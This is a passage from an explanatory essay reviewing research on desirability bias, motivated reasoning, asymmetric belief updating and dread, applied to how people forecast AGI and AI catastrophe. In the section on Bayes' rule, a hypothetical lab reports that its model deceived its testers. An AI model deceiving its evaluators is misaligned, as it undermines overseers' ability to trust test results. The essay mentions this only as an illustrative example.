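Of those asked who would win, 75.4% named their own team, compared with 48.9% of those asked who was more likely to win. A second study, with 314 students, used pictures from an obstacle race in which the same runner was always slightly ahead of the other. Students whose assigned runner won would get a pleasant task, such as rating animal memes, and the others would have to write about an experience of losing. In this study, 82.4% predicted that their own runner would win, compared with 67.6% who called him more likely to win and 64.7% who favoured him on a six-point likelihood scale.

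Almost all the difference between the questions came from people assigned to the side that was behind.

| Contest and question | Named the trailing side: assigned to it | Named the trailing side: assigned to its rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, who will win | 74.1% | 23.7% | 50 points |
| Basketball, who is more likely to win | 31.1% | 29.5% | 2 points |
| Race, who will win | 82.3% | 17.4% | 65 points |
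| Race, who is more likely to win | 44.2% | 15.3% | 29 points |
| Race, six-point likelihood scale | 40.0% | 15.8% | 24 points |

Supporters of the trailing side could see that it was behind, and many said so when asked about likelihood. When asked to predict the result, most of them still chose their own side. Supporters of the leading side had no such conflict, since the evidence favored the outcome they wanted.

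In the race, the two-option likelihood question and the six-point scale gave about the same result, so the biased-guessing account needs to change. Windschitl and colleagues had thought that probability questions resist bias because answers on a continuous scale don't feel like guesses. Park and colleagues propose that prediction and likelihood questions differ in what people take them to mean. In a separate study, 101 people rated whether a coworker's question about a football game was asking for a careful assessment or a hunch. They rated "Which team will win?" slightly closer to a hunch than "Which team is more likely to win?", at 3.34 against 2.88 on a five-point scale.

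The race also shows that desirability bias can affect likelihood judgments. The gap of 24 to 29 points is large, and the students' numerical estimates also shifted towards their own runner. But they gave these estimates after the main question, and some may have chosen numbers to match the winner they had just named. Park and colleagues could not say why the race produced this bias and the basketball game did not. They suggest that students watching the race knew in advance that they would have to make a prediction, so they may have followed it less impartially.

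Windschitl, Miller and colleagues tested the guessing account further in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They had 53 students examine pairs of toy cars, one from a blue team and one from a yellow team, and predict which would win a race down a sloping board. Each student belonged to one of the teams and earned points towards a snack when its cars won. When the two cars looked equally fast, yellow-team students predicted a yellow win 74.6% of the time and blue-team students 43.0%. When one car looked faster, the gap fell to between 3 and 8 percentage points.

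These results fit the biased-guessing account, but that account also implies that people should be more hopeful when luck plays a larger part, because predicting a chancy event feels more like guessing. The researchers ran some races on smooth tracks and others over bumps and posts that diverted the cars unpredictably. The students noticed the difference, yet the bias was about as strong on both, and a second study with even more obstacles gave the same result. The bias seems to depend more on balanced evidence than on randomness. The experimenters followed a fixed script, but they knew which team each student belonged to, a weakness that the 2010 card study had avoided.

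### Money, feedback and football

If biased answers don't reflect what people believe, as Rotter suspected, paying for accuracy should remove the bias. In Krizan and Windschitl's synthesis, the odds ratio for outcome predictions was 2.31 in studies without an accuracy incentive and 2.09 in studies with one, a difference well within chance. They warn against concluding that incentives have no effect, since only five samples, totaling 192 people, used incentives, and in some of those the incentive was just an instruction to be accurate. For probability judgments, the average bias was close to zero with or without incentives.

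Larger payments do not seem to eliminate the bias either. Simmons and Massey, in *Is optimism real?* (2012), offered American football fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Some supported one of the teams and others were neutral. Supporters were much more likely than neutral fans to predict a win for their own team, even for $50. With a $50 prize, a supporter who picks a team with a 40% chance of winning gives up $10 on average, compared with $1 for a $5 prize. This makes it hard to attribute such predictions to carelessness.

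Experience might reduce desirability bias even where money does not, because a forecaster who keeps losing has a reason to correct herself. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, followed fans of the National Football League (NFL) through all 17 weeks of the 2008 season. Each week the fans predicted the winner and margin of every game. They earned up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins, and could see their earnings on a website. The analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 weeks.

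These fans predicted a win for their favourite team 69% of the time and for other teams about 50% of the time, though their favourite teams won half their games on average. The odds ratio is about 2.2, close to the 2.26 from games of chance, although the two figures come from quite different designs. The bias was present in every week and was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

The fans did learn over the season, in that their predictions for games involving their favourite team became more strongly correlated with the results. Massey and colleagues use two weather forecasters to explain how this can happen without reducing bias. One predicts 50°F every day in a city where the average temperature is 50°F, so she is unbiased but doesn't distinguish warm days from cold ones. The other does distinguish them, but his predictions are 10 degrees too high on average. The fans came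 to resemble the second forecaster, getting better at telling which games their team would win while still predicting too many wins.

The fans were not randomly assigned to their teams, so the study is weaker evidence of causation than the card experiments. When Massey and colleagues controlled for bookmakers' forecasts, the quality of the teams and how much each fan knew about them, the favourite-team effect shrank only from 19 to 16 percentage points. They also asked half of the fans each week how badly they wanted their team to win, and fans who wanted it more predicted a win more often. But the fans answered this after making their predictions, so predicting a win may have made them want it more. The payments were also small, averaging about $10 over the season.

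Bets are another way to make a forecast costly, and people who argue about AI sometimes challenge each other to them. Krizan and Windschitl found four experiments in which people bet on games of chance. In one of them, which used cards, 62% of participants placed larger bets on the cards they wanted and 22.5% did the reverse. But participants may dislike betting against themselves. If they bet on a card that will cost them money, drawing it means they win the bet but lose money on the card, which some people find unattractive or confusing. An AI enthusiast who refuses to bet on slow progress could have the same reason, so his refusal is weaker evidence of his beliefs than it seems.

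### From card decks to AI forecasts

Most AI forecasts in surveys are probabilities, or dates attached to a probability, and the experimental evidence of bias in such answers is weak. Public statements about AI are often closer to outcome predictions, such as who will win a contest. Someone might say "We will have AGI by 2030" while privately giving that outcome a 40% chance. Park and colleagues cite research showing a similar gap among petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed after giving it less than a 30% chance. An AI forecaster's probability is therefore a better guide to what they believe than a headline prediction, which is likely to lean further towards their hopes.

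It is harder to tell how these findings apply to forecasts of dates, because none of the experiments described here asked people to name a year. Someone who works out the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing is making a probability judgment, while someone who just names a year may be following a hunch. In surveys of AI researchers, changing the form of the question moves timelines by many years, so a wish might well influence answers to one form more than another.

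The size of the effects shows roughly how much desirability bias could explain. In the darts experiments, one of which produced the largest effect on probabilities in the 2007 synthesis, the two teams' estimates differed by 3 to 10 points. Around 50%, that corresponds to odds ratios of about 1.1 to 1.5. A wish of the same strength would lower a 10% estimate of catastrophe to between 7% and 9%. Estimates of 1% and 25% differ by an odds ratio of 33, which is far more than such a wish could explain, even if only one of the two forecasters had it.

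The calculation could be far too low, because people care much less about a darts game than about human survival. Massey and colleagues argue that a $5 prize may be too weak to produce the bias that strong desires do, so they studied football fans. But they analysed predictions of wins and losses, so their study can't show how much a strong desire changes a stated probability. In card games, people could easily give unbiased answers by copying a known proportion, but AI forecasters have no such proportion to copy. The evidence about AI is also mixed and open to interpretation, and in the toy-car races the bias was strongest when the evidence was balanced. The small positive effect from natural settings is therefore a better guide to AI forecasts than the zero from games of chance, and the true effect could be larger still.

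The football fans' bias survived 17 weeks of results, so quick feedback might not remove the bias of people forecasting AGI or a catastrophe either. The fans did learn to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but the lack of weekly results probably keeps these forecasters from learning to do the same.

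## How a wish could change the weighing of evidence

Unlike a participant in a card experiment, a person forecasting AI has to decide whether things like test scores and the opinions of people she trusts count as evidence, and how much weight to give them. A wish could influence both decisions.

### Wanted conclusions need reasons

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people are not free to believe whatever they like. People who want a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their wish affects which memories and rules of reasoning come to mind while they build the case. They don't notice the ones that fail to come to mind, so they feel objective.

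Experiments on self-image show that a wish can change how people see themselves, but only within limits set by their actual past. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong selected extraverts and introverts, then led some of them to believe that extraversion was beneficial and others that introversion was. Both types described themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was beneficial, but in every condition the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. In a related study, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall occasions when they had behaved like introverts.

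The limit is looser where the facts are open to interpretation. Kunda describes work by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, who found that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on clear ones. For example, everyone can count as unusually sensitive if each person defines sensitivity by her own strong points. The tendency shrank when the researchers made people use specific definitions. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) likewise report in their review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, that motivated reasoning seems especially common when information is ambiguous.

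"AGI" is at least as ambiguous as "sensitive". Someone who wants it soon can count a system that does most office work, while someone who hopes it is far off can require manual work as well. On Kunda's account, a wish should therefore influence a forecast of AGI more easily than a forecast that some model will reach a given score on a given test by 2028. Eager and reluctant forecasters should then give closer forecasts in surveys that fix the definition. But the gap would also narrow if the two groups had simply meant different things by the word, so a narrower gap would not by itself show that wishes had influenced the forecasts.

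People also reason more carefully when they expect to defend a judgment. Kunda reviews an experiment by Tetlock in which participants judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. The order of the evidence swayed participants less if they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their beliefs to others. Learning this only after seeing the evidence did not improve their judgments. Kunda infers that accountability changes how people take in information.

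Participants in these studies had no preferred verdict, so the results show that scrutiny reduces careless errors, not necessarily wishful ones. Scrutiny can also backfire when people don't know a better way to reason. In one study, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details than others did. However, Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments in which payments or reminders to be accurate reduced motivated reasoning itself, at least somewhat. They also cite Carpenter's argument that people indulge a wish only where it doesn't conflict with practical needs. For example, a person's belief that he is a gifted athlete will be tested at his first race.

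Forecasts of human-level AI cannot be checked against the outcome for years. Krizan and Windschitl's work suggests that the prospect of verification therefore only weakly constrains these forecasts, which leaves scrutiny by other people as the main check. Many colleagues already examine forecasters' reasons, but if Tetlock's timing result applies, their questions come too late for someone who formed her view of AI long before she expected to defend it. A forecaster who knows from the start that she must publish her reasons should do better than one who produces a figure when an interviewer asks for it. No experiment described here has tested this with AI forecasts.

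### Polls before the 2016 election

People who support a policy tend to think it works, so a study in its favour is what they both hope for and expect. If they accept the study too easily, the cause may be desirability bias, or it may be *confirmation bias*, a preference for evidence that fits what one already believes.

Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, separated what people wanted from what they expected before the 2016 American presidential election, when many supporters of Donald Trump expected Hillary Clinton to win. They recruited 900 people online and asked them which candidate they wanted to win. Participants then moved a slider between the two names to show who they thought would win and how confident they were. The researchers made sure that about half of the participants wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. Each person then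 read a randomly assigned passage about national polls, with a bar chart, that emphasised either a likely Clinton win or a likely Trump win, and used the slider again. For a Trump supporter who expected Clinton to win, polls favouring Trump were welcome but contradicted that expectation, and the reverse was true of polls favouring Clinton.

The analysis covers 811 people, after exclusions the researchers had specified in advance. Participants moved further towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. Desirability accounted for about 4% of the variation in movement that other factors left unexplained, which corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.4. If the movements followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw welcome polls would have moved further towards the polls than a randomly chosen person who saw unwelcome ones about 61% of the time.

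The effect looks smaller when measured in points on the 100-point slider. Many people began almost certain of the result and had no room to become more certain, so Tappin and colleagues also looked at the 370 who had started within 25 points of the middle. This group moved a median of 3.1 points towards welcome polls and 0.7 towards unwelcome ones. They moved about as far towards polls that confirmed their expectations (1.8 points) as towards polls that contradicted them (2.0). In the full sample, people had moved more towards contradicting polls, and Trump's supporters had appeared more biased than Clinton's, but the lack of room at the ends of the slider seems to explain both results.

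The experiment is good evidence that wishes and prior beliefs can have separate effects. It is weaker evidence that the wish caused the difference, because people were randomly assigned the polls they saw but not the candidate they wanted. A Trump supporter may have thought that pollsters were missing Trump voters, which would be a reason to discount unfavorable polls regardless of who they hoped would win. Hutmacher and colleagues argue more generally that asking people separately about their wishes and beliefs may not disentangle the two, since either may have produced the other. They also report a theory that wishes cannot affect the final step of revising a belief, and that any bias enters earlier, when people select and assess the evidence. An experiment that records beliefs only before and after people see the evidence cannot show at which stage bias enters.

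It can also be hard to tell which news a person welcomes. Tappin and colleagues discuss a study in which strong believers in human-caused climate change revised their beliefs more when they learned that temperatures would rise faster than they had expected. Tappin and colleagues suggest that the many activists who have made the issue part of their identity may welcome such news because it vindicates them, even though they don't want faster warming. An AI researcher who has warned of danger for years could feel the same about a frightening test result. Recording only which outcome she wants would then misclassify the result as unwelcome to her.

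### Why unbiased people react differently to the same news

Even when two people do react differently to the same evidence, neither needs to have a motive. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, an unbiased person multiplies her odds by the *likelihood ratio*. This is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a laboratory reports that its model deceived its testers, and two forecasters agree that such a report is three times as probable if AI will end in catastrophe as if it won't. Their new estimates are:

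- starting from 50%: odds of 1 × 3 = 3, which is 75%
- starting from 5%: odds of 1/19 × 3 = 3/19, which is about 14%

Both forecasters applied the same rule to the same evidence, yet one moved 25 points and the other less than 9. A critic might wrongly accuse the second of dismissing the warning. The rule can also make a person look as though she favours good news or bad news, even when the reassuring evidence is exactly as strong as the alarming evidence, as it is in the table.

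| Estimate of catastrophe before | After alarming evidence | After reassuring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% (up 8.6 points) | 1.7% (down 3.3 points) |
| 50% | 75% (up 25 points) | 25% (down 25 points) |
| 90% | 96.4% (up 6.4 points) | 75% (down 15 points) |

The forecaster at 5% seems to listen mainly to bad news and the forecaster at 90% mainly to good news, and neither is biased.

Earlier beliefs also affect how strong a piece of evidence is. Suppose a company publishes a reassuring safety evaluation of its own model. A reader who trusts the company may think this result is three times as probable if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, and she should become more confident that it is safe. Another reader may think the company would have published something reassuring in either case. For him the likelihood ratio is 1, and he is right not to change his view. His distrust might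 still come from an old wish, but we can't tell from his reaction to the evaluation. Hutmacher and colleagues call this problem *observational equivalence*, meaning that motivated and unmotivated reasoning can produce identical data.

One remedy is to hide a study's result from the people judging its methods. In a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto, which Hutmacher and colleagues describe, participants said whether they supported a policy and whether they thought it worked. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, and only some of them knew its result. Both wishes and prior beliefs contributed to bias in their judgments. Researchers could do the same with AI by asking forecasters to judge the methods of a safety evaluation, telling only half of them the result, and checking whether eager and fearful forecasters disagree more in that half.

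### The dispute over good news and bad news

The best-known evidence that people give welcome news more weight comes from *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011). Participants estimated how likely they were to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as illness or robbery, during their lives. After each estimate they learned how common the event was among people like them, and later they estimated their own risk again. They revised their estimates more when an event was less common than they had thought (good news) than when it was more common (bad news). This asymmetry appeared in 79% of participants.

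Punit Shah, Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues replied in 2016 that unbiased people could produce the same pattern. One of their objections concerns what counts as bad news. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, a defence of the original finding, illustrate it with a person who puts her own risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. The original method treats this as bad news because 30% is higher than her own 10%. But the average is lower than she thought, so Bayes' rule would have her reduce her own estimate to about 6.7%. An experimenter using the original method would count her as an optimist for lowering her estimate after bad news. Garrett and Sharot accept the logic but argue that it matters little in practice, because the asymmetry remained in two earlier studies where researchers also asked people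 to guess the average risk and reclassified the answers accordingly.

A more general objection is that most misfortunes are rare. As Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* explains, Shah and colleagues think that this alone can make rational people look optimistic. Garrett and Sharot's own simulations show how this could happen. If an event has a true frequency of 20%, a person can overestimate it by up to 80 points but underestimate it by only 20. Downward corrections will therefore be larger on average, and for a misfortune a downward correction is good news. For a rare happy event the pattern reverses, as it does in the comparative ratings that Harris and colleagues criticised. Garrett and Sharot simulated 1,000 experiments with participants who answered at random. When the lists were made up mostly of rare events, every experiment showed a significant false bias. When the list was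 balanced around the middle of the scale, only 5% did, as expected by chance.

Each side uses this artefact against the other. Shah and colleagues had found optimism about unpleasant events and pessimism about pleasant ones, and took this as a sign that neither was real. Garrett and Sharot say that their critics' unbalanced lists produced the pessimism, and that the critics had invented the frequencies for pleasant events such as eating at a favourite restaurant. They ran a new study of everyday events in the coming month, using frequencies from a survey, and found that people updated their beliefs more after good news than after bad news for both kinds of event. The question is still open for pleasant events, because *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* describes another study that found the bias only for unpleasant ones.

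Garrett and Sharot's reply on Bayesian updating is stronger. Shah and colleagues had simulated rational people who mostly thought they were safer than average, and those people looked optimistic. Garrett and Sharot found that real participants, on average, did not think they were safer than others. They then compared how much each of 32 participants changed their estimates with how much Bayes' rule required, and the participants fell further short after bad news than after good. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reported a similar result with 27 participants, who moved about one point less after bad news than after good, although Bayes' rule implied that they should have moved about one point more.

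If wishes cause the asymmetry, it should disappear for events that nobody cares about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, ran three preregistered experiments with neutral events and a total of 300 participants. They still found an apparent bias, and the results varied across samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed Burton and colleagues' data, including a fourth experiment. In the pooled data, one of four measures showed a clear bias, and the other three had p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Garrett and Sharot count those three as failures to find a bias, but values so close to the cut-off are poor evidence that none exists. Their own new experiment is more persuasive. A hundred participants judged everyday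 events such as buying laundry detergent, and there was no asymmetry for the events they rated as neutral (*p* = 0.74). However, Garrett and Sharot had not preregistered their study.

Tappin and colleagues cite related economics experiments by Eil and Rao and by Mobius and colleagues, in which people gave more weight to good news about their own abilities or looks. Eil and Rao also found little separate effect of prior beliefs, in line with the election study. Vanity is at stake in these beliefs, so the results may not carry over to beliefs about an industry or a technology. Hutmacher and colleagues regard the whole dispute as unsettled.

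Tests for asymmetric updating among AI forecasters will be subject to the same artefacts. Most AI researchers' catastrophe estimates are low, and a low estimate, even an unbiased forecaster's, rises by more percentage points after bad news than it falls after equally strong good news. A group that favours good news could therefore look balanced, because the two effects would cancel out. Measuring changes in odds instead of percentage points would remove this problem, provided that whoever runs the test also knew how strong each forecaster thought the evidence was.

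### Trading accuracy for a pleasant future

False beliefs lead to bad decisions, but some economists argue that people hold them because expecting a good future gives them pleasure now (*anticipatory utility*), while the harm from a false belief comes later or not at all. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, build on earlier models of this kind by Caplin and Leahy, among others. They also cite real behaviour, such as people at risk of Huntington's disease declining a genetic test that could tell them whether they will get it.

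In Burgh and Melo's model, a person starts with the probabilities that the evidence supports. She then adopts the beliefs that give her the most pleasant expectations, minus a penalty for departing from the evidence. If there are only two outcomes, and the penalty uses the same measure of distance as Caplin and Leahy's, the result is simple:

believed odds of the good outcome = odds on the evidence × e^(u/δ)

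Here *u* is how much better the good outcome would be for her, δ is the penalty for distorting her beliefs, and e is about 2.718. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, so the odds of avoiding one are 4 to 1, and *u* is 1.

| Cost of distortion (δ) | Believed odds of avoiding catastrophe | Believed chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 13.2% |
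| 1 | 10.9 | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 29.6 | 3.3% |

The smaller the penalty for an error, the further the believer drifts from the evidence. Under some other measures of distance, she can even give the bad outcome a probability of zero, which Burgh and Melo call cognitive censoring. The model treats belief as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. A person could reach the same belief through the selective memory search Kunda describes, and Burgh and Melo compare δ to the wish for accuracy in her account.

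Some of the evidence that forecasters make larger errors when mistakes matter less to them comes from stock analysts. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) compares forecasts of companies' earnings and capital spending made by the same analysts on the same dates between 2007 and 2025. Earnings figures arrive quickly and matter for an analyst's career, whereas capital spending figures arrive more slowly, are harder to verify and matter less to the analyst's employer. In the main sample of 16,687 forecasts of each kind, analysts reacted too little to news about earnings and too much to news about capital spending. When an analyst raised a capital spending forecast by 10 units, the outcome fell short of the new forecast by about 0.7 units on average. When an analyst raised an earnings forecast by 10 units, the outcome exceeded the new forecast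 by about 0.6 units on average. For both kinds of forecast, analysts tended more toward overreaction when they looked three or more years ahead.

This fits the idea that people believe what they like when no one will check soon, but the effects are small. Revisions accounted for less than 1% of the variation in forecast errors. Banerjee and colleagues also inferred how much an error harms an analyst from the type of forecast, rather than measuring it. Their version of wishful thinking also differs from the desirability bias in the card experiments. Their analysts enjoy believing that their own information is good, so they trust it too much, whether the news is happy or not. The matching error in AI would be to treat each new model release as more informative than it is, which both enthusiasts and pessimists can do. Banerjee and colleagues predict that forecasts will differ more when errors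 do less harm to the forecaster, and they find this among the analysts. Forecasts of AI do differ widely, but people would also disagree widely about a new technology without any wishful thinking.

Most people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe lose little if they are wrong. One academic's answer to a survey almost never changes what governments or companies do, so she is no less safe believing a mistaken 3% than an accurate 20%. The lower figure also comforts her now, while any embarrassment is years away. In the model, beliefs like hers should drift toward what she hopes is true. A laboratory head who uses her own estimate to set a safety budget has more to lose from error, as does a forecaster with a public record to protect.

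The model is harder to apply to real people than this suggests, because whatever makes an error more harmful often strengthens the wish as well. An investor with her savings in AI companies loses money if she misjudges the timeline, which raises δ, but she also wants AI to arrive soon far more than a bystander does, which raises *u*. Only the ratio of the two matters, so the model doesn't imply that she will be more accurate than the bystander. Researchers have no independent measure of either quantity, so they can fit almost any optimistic estimate by choosing a suitable ratio. Like desirability bias in the strict sense, the model predicts only underestimates of the chance of catastrophe, unless it includes an extra reward such as the pleasure of being proved right.

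The prediction that people think more wishfully when errors matter less to them is easier to test than the model as a whole, because researchers can change the stakes and leave the wish alone. The evidence so far is discouraging. A larger prize did not stop football supporters from favouring their own team, although even that prize may be small next to a fan's loyalty. With AI, researchers could vary time instead of money by asking the same people for some forecasts that they can check within months and others that fall due in the 2040s. If the prediction is right, people's hopes should show more clearly in the distant forecasts. But distant forecasts are also more uncertain, which on Kunda's account also gives a wish more room to influence them, so the test could show that hopes matter without showing why.

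## Whether dread raises or lowers the estimate of a disaster

Almost everyone who forecasts an AI catastrophe dreads it, and psychologists have given two opposite accounts of how dread affects a forecast. In one, people deny a danger because believing it won't happen relieves their fear. This is desirability bias applied to a bad outcome, and it would make catastrophe estimates too low. In the other, dread makes a danger seem more likely, which would make estimates too high. Each account has some experimental support, but the experiments differ in whether the danger was real to the participants and whether anyone could still prevent it.

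### Denying a shock

Most laboratory studies of wishful thinking have used rewards, but *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used the threat of electric shocks. In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam wore a wrist electrode that delivered mild shocks, at a strength each of them had rated between 7 and 9 on a ten-point pain scale. On each of 216 trials, a striped pattern flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and the participant said whether it tilted left or right. Participants knew beforehand which tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, whatever they answered. Accurate answers earned money, so participants had an incentive to report what they saw.

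Participants identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns correctly and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right, so a habit of answering "left" cannot explain the gap. Three further experiments, run online, used the threat of losing money.

| People | Threat | Task | Accuracy gap, harmless minus dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Electric shock | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 4.1 points |
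| 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Losing £1 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patterns | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Losing £1 | Say whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | 8.5 points |

The average gap across all participants was 8.3 points. This counts the bias twice, because someone reluctant to report a dangerous pattern does worse on dangerous patterns and better on harmless ones. If the two kinds were equally common, participants reported a dangerous pattern about 46% of the time instead of the correct 50%.

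Distraction caused by fear does not seem to explain the bias, because it should lower accuracy on every pattern. Compared with rounds in which no money was at risk, accuracy was lower on dangerous patterns but higher on harmless ones. Participants also did not seem to think that a correct answer could prevent a loss. When Engelmann and colleagues asked the online participants what had caused their losses, 81% correctly said the pattern rather than their own answers, and the bias was about as large among them as among the rest.

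Participants in the shock experiment also stated how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewarded honest probabilities. On average they put the chance that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%. This shift is small, but it matters because the card experiments mostly found no bias in stated probabilities. The same change in odds would lower a catastrophe estimate from 10% to about 9.5%. The bias in the answers of the second experiment, the largest of the four, would lower it to about 7.4%.

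In all four experiments, the bias increased significantly as the patterns became harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest. This fits Kunda's view that people reach the conclusions they want only as far as the evidence allows.

A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses with gains. Half of the participants lost 50p from a starting sum of £16 whenever a certain pattern appeared, and the other half gained 50p whenever it appeared. Expected earnings were the same for both groups. The first group was biased by about 14 points towards the harmless pattern. The second group leaned about 5 points away from the pattern that paid them. Some people in the second group may have been hedging, since a person who denies seeing a winning pattern can still collect the accuracy bonus if there was no win. Their lean was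 small among those who described themselves as risk-seeking, which supports this explanation. Engelmann and colleagues think the difference between losses and gains helps explain why earlier experiments, which mostly offered prizes, found so little wishful thinking.

### What money and temperament change

In the first three experiments, raising the prize for accuracy from €1 to €20, or from 5p to £10, did not reduce the bias. Participants took longer to answer for the larger prize and said they concentrated harder, so they had noticed it. The threat of losing £5 instead of 10p made people more anxious but increased the bias by only 2.7 points, which is within chance. These results count against models like Burgh and Melo's, in which the believer weighs the comfort of a belief against the harm of being wrong.

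In the dot experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots, and a larger prize did reduce bias among those who sometimes counted. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias, while the 53% who never counted were right 73% of the time. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, and not at all beyond it. A prize then helps only if it leads people to get clearer evidence. Nobody can find the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting, so on this view rewards for accuracy would do little to correct a comforting estimate.

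People also differed consistently in their bias, which correlated at about 0.5 between one half of the trials and the other. A minority leaned towards the dangerous answer. Participants who scored high on *defensive pessimism*, a habit of expecting the worst, tended to be less biased, though the link was clear only among people who found the instructions easy to follow. If such a trait extends to forecasts of AI, two people who dread a catastrophe equally could give different estimates because one denies danger more readily. It may not extend that far, since Engelmann and colleagues reported in a 2022 working paper with the same title that a person's bias in the experiments was unrelated to how much they worried about climate change.

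### Inflating a danger that someone can prevent

Participants in the shock experiment could only wait, but Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, studied a danger that someone might still avert and found the opposite bias. They showed people online a picture of an orchard of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing a tree. Some participants read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous apples, and others that they bore sour ones. Everyone then estimated the chance that the farmer's young daughter would pick an apple from a yellow tree if she chose at random. Both groups saw the same picture, so their estimates should have been the same.

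Participants gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous. The effect appeared in three studies with about 400 people in total, and the test statistics imply a difference of roughly three to five percentage points. Psychologists call this a *severity effect*, a tendency to judge an event more likely because it would be very bad.

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, had already proposed an explanation. People who are unsure of a probability lean towards the error that would do less harm, which Weber calls a response to an asymmetric loss function. Someone whose colleague has meningitis may miss the early symptoms and die if she underrates her own risk, but if she overrates it, she loses an afternoon at the doctor's. If the colleague has a cold, neither error matters much.

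If this explanation is right, the severity effect should disappear when no decision depends on the estimate, and Harris and colleagues tested this. In one study the apples were always poisonous. Some participants read that the farmer had run out of ways to keep his daughter away from the trees. Others read that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which might itself hurt her, and wanted their estimate to help him choose. The second group's estimates were about three points higher on average, although the groups did not differ when more than 90% of the trees were yellow. Fear of the outcome cannot explain the difference, because both groups were estimating the chance of the same poisoning.

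Another study described an air force choosing a training area where debris might fall on a town or on wasteland. The threat to the town raised probability estimates only when the choice of site was still open. This support is limited, because planned comparisons between the groups showed the pattern but the overall interaction between severity and control was not statistically significant. In two studies left out of the article, the same researchers described a bomber that had to drop its bomb somewhere on a map showing a river and either a city or empty fields. Nothing could change where the bomb fell, and people gave the city and the fields the same probability of being hit. If people simply denied threats, they would have given the city a lower probability. However, these participants were reading a story about strangers, whereas Engelmann and colleagues' participants were waiting for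 a shock.

The larger error in the orchard studies may have little to do with severity. When fewer than 5% of the trees were yellow, even people judging sour apples put the chance at about 13%. People often overrate small probabilities, and the answer scale moved in steps of five points, which made low answers harder to give. Many catastrophe estimates are in this low range, so some may be too high for reasons unrelated to dread.

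### Arousal and anxiety

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, explained inflated estimates differently. Having a stake in an event excites or alarms people, and they may mistake that arousal for a sign that the event is likely. This *stake-likelihood hypothesis* predicts that both hoped-for and dreaded events will seem likelier than neutral ones. Vosgerau reported four studies in support, including one with soccer fans. If the hypothesis is true, a person with strong feelings about AI would give high probabilities to both utopia and extinction.

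De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, repeated Vosgerau's work with both the original procedures and new ones, and could not reproduce the results. Their statistical summary of the evidence favoured no effect. Harris is also an author of the rival explanation, based on the unequal consequences of errors, so independent replications would be welcome. On present evidence, though, the stake-likelihood hypothesis is a poor explanation of anyone's estimate.

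Temperament may still affect the estimate. *To risk or not to risk*, a paper on anxiety and danger, reports that people with an anxious disposition see bad events as both more severe and more likely. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who think bad events are likely have good reason to be anxious. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the dot and tilt experiments, in which people who felt more anxious about losing money showed, if anything, slightly more denial.

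### Disliking the technology

A person can dislike a technology without dwelling on the worst thing it might do. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues coined the term *affect heuristic* for relying on one's general feeling about something to judge its risks and benefits. People who dislike nuclear power rate its risks high and its benefits low, and people who like it do the reverse. Yet among technologies in use, risks and benefits should if anything rise together, because few people accept a technology that is both dangerous and useless.

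In 2000, Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson reported experiments that tested whether feeling drives these ratings. They told participants about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Many participants who learned that its benefits were large, for example, also lowered their rating of its risks. In another experiment, participants who had to answer quickly showed a stronger inverse relationship between their ratings of risk and benefit, as one would expect if people rely on feeling when they have no time to think.

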